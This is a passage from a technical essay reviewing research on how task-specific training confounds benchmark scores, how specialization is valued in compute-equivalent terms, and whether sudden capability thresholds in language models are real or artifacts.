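*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines how training on the test task affects benchmark scores. Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a benchmark's task but doesn't contain its test questions. It isn't cheating, and by late 2023 developers had begun to describe it openly. Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining, StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to resemble question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by testing candidates on benchmarks.

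The researchers collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They could not find out how much task training each model had received. Instead, they fine-tuned all of the models on the same task data and tested them again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted the equation

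accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

where C is pretraining compute, r is the accuracy of guessing and c marks the take-off point, the compute at which scores leave that level. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

| Comparison, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of newer models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
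| Lead of newer models, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lead of older models with task training over older models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| Lead between those two groups, after further fine-tuning of both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The bottom two rows come from a check on the method. The researchers gave some older models task training, which produced a lead much like that of the newer models. They then removed the lead by giving both groups the same training.

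After heavy fine-tuning, the adjusted scores still rose with pretraining compute, so the fine-tuning had not simply pushed every model to the same score. The fitted equation explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. The difference between old and new models at the same compute disappeared. The result rests on public models that differ in many ways, and the researchers set out the assumptions that a causal conclusion requires.

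Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU seems to come from skill at multiple choice. The researchers tested this with ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. These benchmarks usually don't show the model the options, and instead take the option it gives the highest probability as its answer. Tested this way, newer models led by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, the leads grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. Removing the listed options from MMLU cut the lead there from 6.8 points to 0.8. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not clearly know more.

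GSM8K differs because a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems has probably learned some mathematics along with the answer format. "Uncounted training" therefore includes both familiarity with a test and practice in the subject. Both raise the score, but practice is far more likely to carry over to real work.

The adjustment also reduced the field's apparent progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy achieved at each level of compute, before and after November 2023, and measured the area between the two curves. With the adjustment, that area fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. The unadjusted trend already included the effects of a good deal of specialized training.

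### A take-off point that moves

In the same study, the older models' MMLU scores stayed near 25% until pretraining compute reached about 10²² FLOP, then climbed sharply. The rise was still sharp under the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended as a remedy for apparent jumps. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models in stages and, after each stage, re-estimated the compute level at which scores began to rise. They also tested how well a straight line against the logarithm of compute fit the scores.

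| Task examples seen | Take-off point (FLOP) | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

Those who think leaps are an artifact can point to the right-hand column. With enough task training, a broken curve became nearly straight, even though the metric was still plain accuracy. Small models' results then became useful for predicting those of large models, and the ability that had seemed to appear at 10²² FLOP turned out to have been growing all along. The older models had apparently been gaining knowledge they could not express in the form the test required.

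Those who worry about sudden gains can cite the middle column, which shows that task training lowered the take-off point 23-fold. At their average length, 64,000 examples contain about 19 million tokens. Training on that many tokens takes less than 0.01% of the pretraining compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which is near the original take-off point. A model trained with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP would have scored about as well as guessing, then well above chance after this small amount of fine-tuning.

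Both sides are right, because each is varying a different quantity. Accuracy rises smoothly with pretraining compute when every model has had ample task training, but it can also rise a great deal at negligible cost when pretraining compute stays fixed and task training increases from nothing. The study establishes an offset between models with and without task training, but not whether a single model's score jumps during fine-tuning, because it fits the take-off points across a whole group of models and has only four stages.

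The result also shows that counting domain compute is not enough. Adding 0.01% to a model's total compute barely changes its position on an ordinary compute chart. On a separate logarithmic axis for domain compute, the same addition might be a factor of two or a factor of a thousand, depending on how much task material the model had already been trained on in pretraining, which nobody measured. Equal fine-tuning avoids this problem by giving every model so much task training that earlier differences no longer matter. It can therefore show that uncounted training explains a lead, but not how much of that training there was.

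### Preparation without a training set

Equal fine-tuning needs suitable data, and the choice of data affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. Other tests, such as the AIME mathematics competition, have no official training set.

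Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions. The model first practices on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers the remaining questions many times without seeing any solutions, and training rewards answers that match its most common one. The choice of the single labeled problem changed the final accuracy on MATH500 by less than 1%. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, where they did almost as well, so memorizing the questions does not explain the gains.

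Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published scores, those versions beat the base model by 27 points on average. After every model received the same preparation, the lead nearly disappeared, and the base model scored higher than several of the fine-tuned versions. They conclude that many reported reasoning gains reflect familiarity with the task.

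That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the base model may have acquired the same ability as its rivals by a shorter route. The starting model was also a mathematics specialist already, so the experiment shows that the final stage of specialization adds little but does not measure the effect of the much larger stage before it. Finally, the 27 points come from scores in different papers, which may have used different testing conditions.

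One group of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the output of the much stronger R1, kept its lead after equal preparation. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher adds reasoning ability that task familiarity cannot supply. But if the teacher's compute counts toward the student's domain training, equal preparation does not remove the whole difference in domain training between the models.

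Wang and Heckel also tested models on a clinical benchmark that requires a diagnosis from a patient's history, examination and laboratory results. The models did poorly without preparation, but after it they reached an accuracy that the researchers describe as comparable to that of human doctors. A low score on an unfamiliar professional task may therefore reflect the form of the test more than what the model could do after a short period of training.

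### Compute-equivalent gain

Benchmark points are a poor unit for comparing such effects, since ten points may be easy to gain on one test and nearly impossible on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert the effects into compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C is improved by some enhancement, such as fine-tuning on domain data, and ordinary training alone would need compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is then C′/C. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the same idea as a leftward shift of the whole curve of capability against compute, since a better method reaches each level of capability with less compute.

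The gain does not depend on the scoring rule, provided that one rule is a strictly monotone function of the other. To see why, let S(C) be the score that ordinary training achieves with compute C, and suppose that S always rises with C. Let s* be the score of the specialized model. The gain is then

S⁻¹(s*) / C

where S⁻¹ gives the compute that corresponds to a score. Now replace every score s by g(s), where g is strictly increasing. The ordinary curve becomes g(S(C)), and the specialized model's score becomes g(s*). The matching compute C′ must satisfy

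g(S(C′)) = g(s*)

A strictly increasing function never gives two different scores the same value, so S(C′) = s*. This equation also determined C′ before the change, so the gain is the same. The same holds for a strictly decreasing g, such as the one that turns a log-likelihood into a loss. This is why the specialized model in the example with 50-token answers had the same lead in compute under exact match, edit distance and loss.

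Real benchmarks break the conditions of the proof in several ways. For example, on a test that small models fail completely, S is flat at zero and so has no inverse there. Many levels of compute match the same score, which leaves the ratio without a definite value. Davidson and colleagues similarly warn that a very high gain can simply mean that more ordinary training hardly helps on that benchmark. This is most likely in domains with a large transfer gap.

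Average benchmark score and average log-likelihood can rank two models differently, even if the two metrics agree on every single question. For example, on a two-question test, a general model might give each correct answer a probability of 0.5, while a specialized model gives them 0.9 and 0.2. Sampling one answer per question, the specialized model gets 55% right on average and the general model 50%. But the specialized model's average log-likelihood is lower, at −0.86 compared with −0.69. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore above 1 under accuracy and below 1 under log-likelihood. Specialized training is especially likely to have this effect because it improves performance on some questions and neglects others.

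The gain also depends on the benchmark and scale. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 when measured by how often human judges preferred its answers, above 130 on a few language benchmarks, and none on many others. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, typically using less than 1% of the original training compute. In one case, training small models on programming puzzles written by models produced a gain above 22 on a coding test, using 0.04% of the original training compute.

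### Minerva

Google's Minerva is a good case because its developers published scores before and after specialization at three model sizes. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, continued pretraining the PaLM models on a mixture that was 95% scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They kept the mathematical notation, much of which ordinary cleaning of web data strips out. The original PaLM training had not included these sources, and the researchers did not explicitly train Minerva on the benchmarks.

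| Parameters | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% → 14.1% | 4.1% → 16.2% | 22.0% → 35.6% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% → 27.6% | 33.0% → 52.4% | 39.1% → 53.9% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% → 33.6% | 56.5% → 58.8% | 58.7% → 63.9% |

MATH is a collection of 12,000 middle and high school problems, on which the best published score had been 6.9%. The smallest Minerva model outscored the largest PaLM on MATH, although PaLM's training had used about 67 times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated that the technical training was equivalent to more than 67 times as much training compute. The result and the estimate were the same for OCWCourses, a set of undergraduate science problems from MIT. On GSM8K and the MMLU subjects, Minerva with 62 billion parameters scored slightly below the largest PaLM, and they estimated a gain of about 5 times.

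They summarize this as a large gain in mathematics and a small one in STEM subjects, but the labels don't fit the tests, since GSM8K is mathematics and OCWCourses is largely science. Difficulty is a better dividing line. At 8 billion parameters, Minerva led PaLM by nearly equal margins on MATH (12.6 points), GSM8K (12.1) and the MMLU subjects (13.6). PaLM overtook the small Minerva on GSM8K and MMLU with about eight times as much compute, but not on MATH, even with 67 times as much. This is because ordinary scaling improved PaLM far more on GSM8K, from 4.1% to 56.5%, than on MATH, from 1.5% to 8.8%.

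The gain on MATH is at least 67, but it is nearly impossible to say how much higher it might be. Davidson and colleagues got 1,700 by fitting a straight line to PaLM's accuracy against the logarithm of compute, though they regard some of their results from this method as implausibly high. A line through only the smallest and largest PaLM models gives about 1,400, and using the logarithms of their scores instead gives about 200. No PaLM model scored 14.1%, so these estimates depend on extrapolating the curve. Their disagreement does not contradict the proof, which assumes that the ordinary curve is known. The bound of 67 needs no such extrapolation and stays the same for any monotone rescoring of accuracy.

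One weakness of the bound is that the largest PaLM had too little training data for its size. Dividing the same compute better between model size and data would have raised its score and reduced the measured gain.

The extra training used little compute compared with pretraining. The usual figure of about 10% comes from Davidson and colleagues, who calculated it from chip-hours. Measured in tokens, the share varies by model. PaLM's pretraining used 780 billion tokens, and the continued training added 164 billion (21%) for the smallest model, 109 billion (14%) for the middle one and 26 billion (3%) for the largest. Since the bound of 67 comes from the smallest model, 21% is the relevant figure, and counting it lowers the bound to about 55. Minerva would still look like an extraordinary departure from trend on a chart of total compute.

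Minerva's MATH score rises at a nearly constant rate when plotted against domain compute, estimated as six times the parameters times the extra training tokens. Continued training used 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the smallest model, 4.1 × 10²² for the middle one and 8.4 × 10²² for the largest. Per tenfold increase in this compute, the score rises by about 20 points between the smallest and middle models and about 19 between the middle and largest. Against total compute, the slope drops sharply from 16 to 7. This difference is expected if uncounted domain training explains the leap, because the largest model had seen by far the least technical text for its size. But three points can fall on a line by chance, and GSM8K does not show the same pattern, since its slope against domain compute falls from 53 to 20.

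The published scores cover only the start and end of the specialized training, so they show a large offset but cannot show whether performance jumped in between.

### Estimates since Minerva

Reasoning models are the more recent test of how much post-training improves a model. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 on MATH, GPQA (a set of difficult science questions) and a mock version of AIME. The estimated gain for early reasoning models was on the order of tenfold. Part of that gain comes from letting the model write out long reasoning before it answers, which uses extra compute on every question. Ho and Berg, who made the estimate, attribute about half of the gain to the training itself.

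A gain of 10 does not show that reasoning training does less than Minerva's technical text did, because the gain depends on the starting point, and GPT-4o was a much stronger one than PaLM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds the same dependence in pretraining. The move from older recurrent networks to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data could together account for most of the measured efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023. Both changes are worth more at larger scales, so as compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, measured efficiency would have improved even without new inventions. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise separates methods whose benefit depends on scale from those, such as layer normalization, that help at every size. It measures gains on cross-entropy loss, which registers partial improvements,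 so thresholded scoring does not explain the dependence on scale.

If the benefit of specialization changes with scale, its value in compute becomes ambiguous. It could mean how much more compute an ordinary model needs to match a given enhanced model, or how much less compute an enhanced model needs to match a given ordinary one. Davidson and colleagues point out that the two ratios then differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which tracks progress across many models, similarly distinguishes between needing less compute for the same capability and getting more capability from the same compute. A claim that specialization was worth some multiple of compute is incomplete without the scale and direction of the comparison.

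Uncounted domain training also affects estimates of general progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's compute figures with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months. On the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that later models are more likely to have had training aimed at benchmarks, and the author agreed that this was an important limitation. In the earlier work on MMLU and GSM8K, equal fine-tuning removed about five-sixths of the apparent progress, which suggests how large the correction could be. Nobody has repeated that adjustment across the newer models behind the 60-fold figure, so the share that reflects general efficiency is unknown.

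## The case for real thresholds

Some breaks from trend remain after researchers switch to a continuous metric and control what each model trains on. Most of the evidence comes from small models that researchers trained to study the question. The breaks include jumps and kinks. At a kink, a flat curve starts to slope upward, and the rise that follows may be gradual. A kink is enough to make a forecast wrong, because extending the flat part of the curve predicts no improvement.

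### A threshold in pretraining loss

Two models trained with the same compute can have different losses, depending on how their developers divided it between model size and training data. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and they tested a checkpoint of each about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

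Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, which covered trivia, reading comprehension, common sense and pronoun reference, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The 28 smaller runs all ended with a loss near 2.2, so their scores on these four benchmarks showed no upward trend to extrapolate.

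Because loss falls smoothly with model size, a threshold in loss is also a threshold in size. With the number of training tokens fixed, Du and colleagues use the scaling law

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that an unlimited number of parameters would leave. The loss reaches a threshold η when

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

For example, suppose that L∞ is 1.7, that a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.7, and that the part above 1.7 halves with each tenfold increase in size. The loss then reaches 2.2 at 10 billion parameters. Models with 1, 2 and 5 billion parameters would all score at chance, although their loss would fall with each increase in size.

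### Continuous scores that improve without any learning

Du and colleagues rescored the MMLU and C-Eval results with two continuous metrics, the probability the model assigned to the correct answer and the Brier score. The break at 2.2 remained under both metrics.

A model's Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. The score adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. On four-option questions whose answers are spread evenly, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores half that, 0.75, without using any information about the question. In the experiment, the Brier score did fall while the loss was above 2.2, but it was no better than 0.75.

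Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, guessing earns 0.25 on questions with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smooth improvement among the smaller models would then have been progress toward the level of guessing.

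The log-likelihood of the correct answer has a similar weakness. Suppose a model's probability for every option on a question rises from 0.01 to 0.04 because it has learned that an answer comes next. The log-likelihood of the correct answer rises by 1.39, but the model still cannot tell which option is correct. A continuous metric measures skill at multiple choice only if it compares the options.

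The evidence still has gaps. Even on a test as long as MMLU, with 14,042 questions, chance variation can hide a gain of about 0.7 points, so slow early improvement at losses above 2.2 could look like no progress. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the break is a change in slope rather than a jump. Du and colleagues also applied continuous metrics only to the two exam benchmarks, so the scoring rule could still explain the threshold on GSM8K, where a problem counts only if the final answer is right.

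The answer format may also contribute to the sharp rise in MMLU scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the rise remained when they used the Brier score but faded after models practiced the task. Du and colleagues respond that RACE, their reading-comprehension benchmark, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples, yet scores on it improved from the start. They attribute the difference between the two benchmarks to difficulty.

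The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to this experiment's setup, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Every model was also trained on the same mixture of text, so the experiment is evidence for a threshold in general training but cannot show what happens when a developer adds more text from one domain.

### Changing the share of domain data

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, varied the share directly. They invented several sets of people and gave each person a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Each fact appeared in five wordings. They trained models of the Pythia design from scratch on a mixture of these biographies and educational web pages. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "birthplace is",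 and counted the answer as correct only if it matched exactly. Guessing would be right about 0.4% of the time.

They trained models with 410 million parameters on 1.28 million biographies, using 32 billion tokens in total. With mixing ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, recall was 0.39%, 0.42% and 0.45%, no better than guessing. With a ratio of 0.4 it was about 80%. For models with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies, Gu and colleagues used smaller steps and trained three models at each ratio:

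| Mixing ratio | Approximate appearances of each biography | Average recall | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 0.35 | 350 | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 0.40 | 400 | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 0.45 | 450 | 58.1% | 3.1 |

In these smaller models, recall stays flat and then climbs over several steps, so the shape is closer to a kink than a jump. The jump in the larger models might also look more gradual if there were results between 0.3 and 0.4. However, the break also appeared in validation loss, so it does not depend on exact-match scoring. The pattern held when the batch size or learning rate changed. It also held in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, though their training used far fewer biographies and was much shorter.

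Recall changed more steeply in a variation on the experiment. Gu and colleagues kept the ratio at 0.2 for the 410-million-parameter model and removed some of the biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often. Recall was 39.8% with 720,000 biographies but 1.2% with 800,000, where each appeared only 10% less often. These are single runs, but the steps between settings are much finer than in the main experiment.

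### More training at the same share

Gu and colleagues tested whether the models at low ratios had simply not seen the biographies often enough. Recall stayed near zero when they trained two models for longer at a ratio of 0.2. The 70-million-parameter model trained for 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and the 410-million-parameter model trained for four times as long, until each had appeared about 200 times.

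Differences in domain compute cannot explain this result. By the end of the longer run, the smaller model had trained on about 102 billion tokens of biographies at a ratio of 0.2 and recalled almost nothing. The same design recalled 58% at a ratio of 0.45, with one-seventh as many biography tokens and one-sixteenth as much total training. The share of biographies in the training data therefore matters separately from their amount, which is a serious problem for the view that a full count of domain training would restore the trend.

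The threshold may still be a very steep rise in the training required, rather than an absolute barrier. Gu and colleagues measured how many training steps the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach 40% recall. Above a mixing ratio of 0.4, the number of steps was inversely proportional to the ratio, so halving the ratio doubled the training required. Below 0.4, the number rose much faster as the ratio fell. At 0.25, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as a power law fitted to the higher ratios predicted, and more than twice as many as an exponential curve predicted. Enough training might succeed at 0.2, but the amount needed would be impractical.

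Developers often specialize a model in a separate training stage with a very high share of domain data, such as the 95% technical mixture that Google used for Minerva. If the same mechanism operates in large models, domain text that had little effect as a small part of pretraining could have a large effect in such a stage. Gu and colleagues tested something similar by continuing the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. At a ratio of 0.2 with 2.56 million biographies, recall was 0.4%. When they removed half the biographies but kept the ratio and training length the same, recall rose to 33%.

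### How limited capacity produces a threshold

A model can learn none of the facts in the biographies even when it has room for all of them. Gu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models stored about 2 bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a model with 410 million parameters could store about 820 million bits. The five random facts about each person contain about 46 bits, so the facts about 1.28 million people would take up about 58 million bits, or 7% of the model's capacity.

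Gu and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the two kinds of text compete for capacity. Training reduces the average loss over the whole mixture, so each unit of capacity is best used where it reduces that average most. Web text has some very common patterns and many progressively rarer ones, so each additional unit used on it reduces the loss by less than the one before. But the random biographies all appear equally often, and learning one doesn't help with any other, so each unit used on them reduces the loss by the same amount until the model has learned them all.

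For example, suppose a model has ten units of capacity and the biographies need two. The mth unit used for web text reduces the loss on web text by 60/m, and each unit used for biographies reduces the loss on biographies by 14. To find the effect on the average loss, we multiply the reduction on web text by its share of the data, 1 − r, and the reduction on biographies by their share, r.

| Mixing ratio r | Saving from the tenth unit on web text | Saving from a unit on biographies | Units spent on biographies | Biographies learned |
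|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.32 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 45% |
| 0.35 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.40 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2 | 100% |

At a ratio of 0.2, even the least useful unit of capacity on web text helps more than a unit on biographies would, so the best model learns no biographies. The two benefits are equal at 0.3. Above that, capacity moves to biographies until moving more would lose as much on web text as it gains on biographies. This shifts 0.9 units at a ratio of 0.32, and by 0.35 the best model learns all the biographies.

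The average loss over the mixture changes smoothly throughout. Just above 0.3, the capacity that moves to biographies lowers the average loss almost exactly as much as it did in its old use, so the average barely changes even though the loss on biographies falls steeply. A developer who monitored only the average would miss that fall.

Gu and colleagues prove that when a model trains only on equally frequent facts, its loss falls linearly as capacity grows. When the training data also includes a second domain, such as web text, the two compete for capacity. They also prove that the best possible model then learns none of the facts below a certain capacity and all of them above a higher one.

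The proofs concern an ideal learner that always makes the best use of its capacity. Real training may fall short, and the steep rise in training steps at low ratios shows that speed matters as well as capacity. The theory explains why longer training doesn't help at a ratio of 0.2, but an obstacle in training might produce a similar curve.

### Thresholds that follow a power law

The theory also gives the position of the threshold. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as a power law with exponent α, the critical mixing ratio is proportional to

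1 / (p × M^(α+1))

where p is the frequency of each fact within the domain data. The critical ratio therefore falls as models grow. It also falls when the same domain tokens cover fewer facts, because each fact then appears more often, which is why removing biographies raised recall.

To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies, and kept the overall mixing ratio at 0.01. For each model size, they found the critical frequency at which recall fell below 80%. This frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on an α of 0.283 estimated from the loss on web text. A model ten times as large can therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare under the measured exponent, compared with 19 times under the predicted one.

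For real facts, Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages. They could not count how often each fact appeared in the training data, so they used page views as a rough substitute. In the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 model families, the minimum popularity at which a model reliably recalled a fact generally fell with model size, following a power law. The fit is loose. They used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not published, and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

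If the position of a threshold follows a power law, a developer with several models on both sides of it could estimate where a larger model will cross it, so the gain need not be a surprise. Small models that are all below the threshold don't allow such an estimate. At ratios up to 0.3, the 410-million-parameter models did no better than guessing, and nothing in their recall suggested that it would reach 80% at the next step. Gu and colleagues warn that tests of small models on a small domain may therefore be of little use for predicting how larger ones will perform.

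Changing the form of the data can also move a model across the threshold. In continued pretraining on real Wikipedia biographies, Gu and colleagues rewrote each person's name, birth date and occupation as one short line and replaced some of the ordinary text with these lines. This roughly tripled the frequency of each fact while the mixing ratio stayed at 0.1, and the number of facts learned rose 20-fold. The models trained with and without these lines received the same number of domain tokens, so comparing token counts would not have revealed the difference in training.

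### From facts to procedures

Assessors of dangerous capabilities are usually more concerned with what a model can do than with which facts it can recall, so Gu and colleagues also tested two simple procedures. In the first, a model had to calculate the slope of the line between two points. The researchers removed every page containing the word "slope" from OpenWebMath, a large collection of mathematical web pages, added their own worked examples, and mixed the result with ordinary web text. As with the biographies, accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply as they increased either the size of the model or the share of mathematics in the mix.

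Memorization cannot explain the result. With coordinates from 0 to 99, there are 99 million different problems, and a typical model solved 60% of new ones after seeing fewer than 3.5 million. The second procedure was to find the largest of 30 numbers. A model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 3,500 different lists out of about 10⁶⁰ possible ones.

These results make it more plausible that a skill could have a threshold in domain data. But the researchers scored only the final answer, so the scoring rule may account for some of the sharpness. Both tasks also consist of one short procedure repeated in a fixed format. Breaking into a computer network requires many different procedures, and Gu and colleagues leave complex reasoning to later work.

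The biographies were uniform too. They all appeared equally often and were equally hard to learn, so they became worth learning at nearly the same mixing ratio. Real domains contain common and rare facts, and easy and hard methods, each with its own threshold. If a domain has 100 skills whose thresholds are spread evenly between mixing ratios of 0.01 and 0.50, its average score will rise by about 2 points for each increase of 0.01, even if the model learns each skill all at once. Gu and colleagues accept that breaks may be less visible in mixed data but maintain that they still apply to single facts and procedures. A domain's average score can therefore rise smoothly even when one ability that matters to an assessor changes suddenly.

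### Runs that split into two groups

Most scaling studies train only one model at each size because training is expensive. If two models with the same design and data can end up with quite different abilities, some apparent thresholds may come from chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this variation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by repeating the same training from many random starting points.

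In their main experiment with an existing language model, they used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with 500 million parameters. They replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, which damaged its ability to answer questions. They then continued its pretraining on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU training data. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, using different random numbers each time.

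| Share of MMLU data | Accuracy of the 80 models on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near zero |
| 10% | One group near zero, the other at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | All around 25% or more |

The models that scored near zero did worse than the 25% expected from guessing because they failed to produce a valid option. At a share of 10%, some models with the same design and data could follow the format and others could not, with few in between.

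The split also appeared in log-likelihood. Zhao and colleagues checked it with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from a distribution with a single peak. A departure as large as theirs would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Log-likelihood also showed separate groups among the poorly performing models at 5%, which had looked alike under accuracy. The models' ordinary training losses formed a single smooth peak, so loss alone would not have revealed which group a model belonged to.

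### How a smooth probability gives a sudden jump

Suppose that successful runs of some model score 80 on a test and failed runs score 5. If the chance of success rises by 20 percentage points with each step in model size, the average over many runs rises steadily. A developer who trains one model at each size sees something else:

| Step in model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Developer A | Developer B |
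|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 30% | 27.5 | 5 | 80 |
| 3 | 50% | 42.5 | 80 | 5 |
| 4 | 70% | 57.5 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 90% | 72.5 | 80 | 80 |

Developer A would report a jump of 75 points at the third size. Developer B would see an early success followed by a failure. With these probabilities, 57% of developers would see one clean jump, which could come at any of four steps. Each jump is real, because the models before it lack the ability and the models after it have it, but the size at which it appears depends partly on luck.

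Zhao and colleagues observed this pattern in small transformers that they trained from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size. The most common result rose abruptly at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure that gives full weight to the one digit that can make a sum wrong.

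The addition experiment still had a real threshold. The smallest models never succeeded, and the share of successful runs rose suddenly when the number of layers increased from two to three. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a developer who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated it.

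A falling chance of success can also explain why some scores get worse before they improve, a pattern that Wei had cited against the mirage argument. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell and later recovered as they made their models wider. The average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded for a time, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

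A smooth change in probability does not explain every case, even in the same paper. In a grammar experiment, the researchers varied the share of training sentences with a nested structure. Such sentences favor the correct English rule for forming questions over a simpler wrong one. At a share of 10%, the average accuracy over 80 runs rose from near zero to about 80%. Averaging should have smoothed out the luck of single runs, so the chance of success must have risen steeply. Some runs still learned the wrong rule when all the sentences were nested.

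Luck doesn't explain the threshold in the biography experiment either. If some runs near the threshold had succeeded and others had failed, recall would often have differed widely among the three models at each ratio, but its standard deviation was never more than about 3 points. Three runs are too few to exclude rare outcomes, but average recall rose by 50 points between ratios of 0.30 and 0.45, far more than the variation at any one ratio.

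Qwen2.5 could answer MMLU questions before the researchers damaged it, and the two groups of models differed mainly in whether they relearned to give a valid option. Some models in the successful group still scored no better than guessing, so the experiment shows a split in learning an answer format, with only a partial recovery of knowledge. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B relearned the format consistently with a 10% share of MMLU data, and splits appeared only with less. Nobody has trained a frontier model from scratch dozens of times, so the amount of luck in a frontier result is unknown. All of these experiments used next-token prediction, and sudden learning in reinforcement learning may have different causes.

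### Thousands of models without a sharp transition

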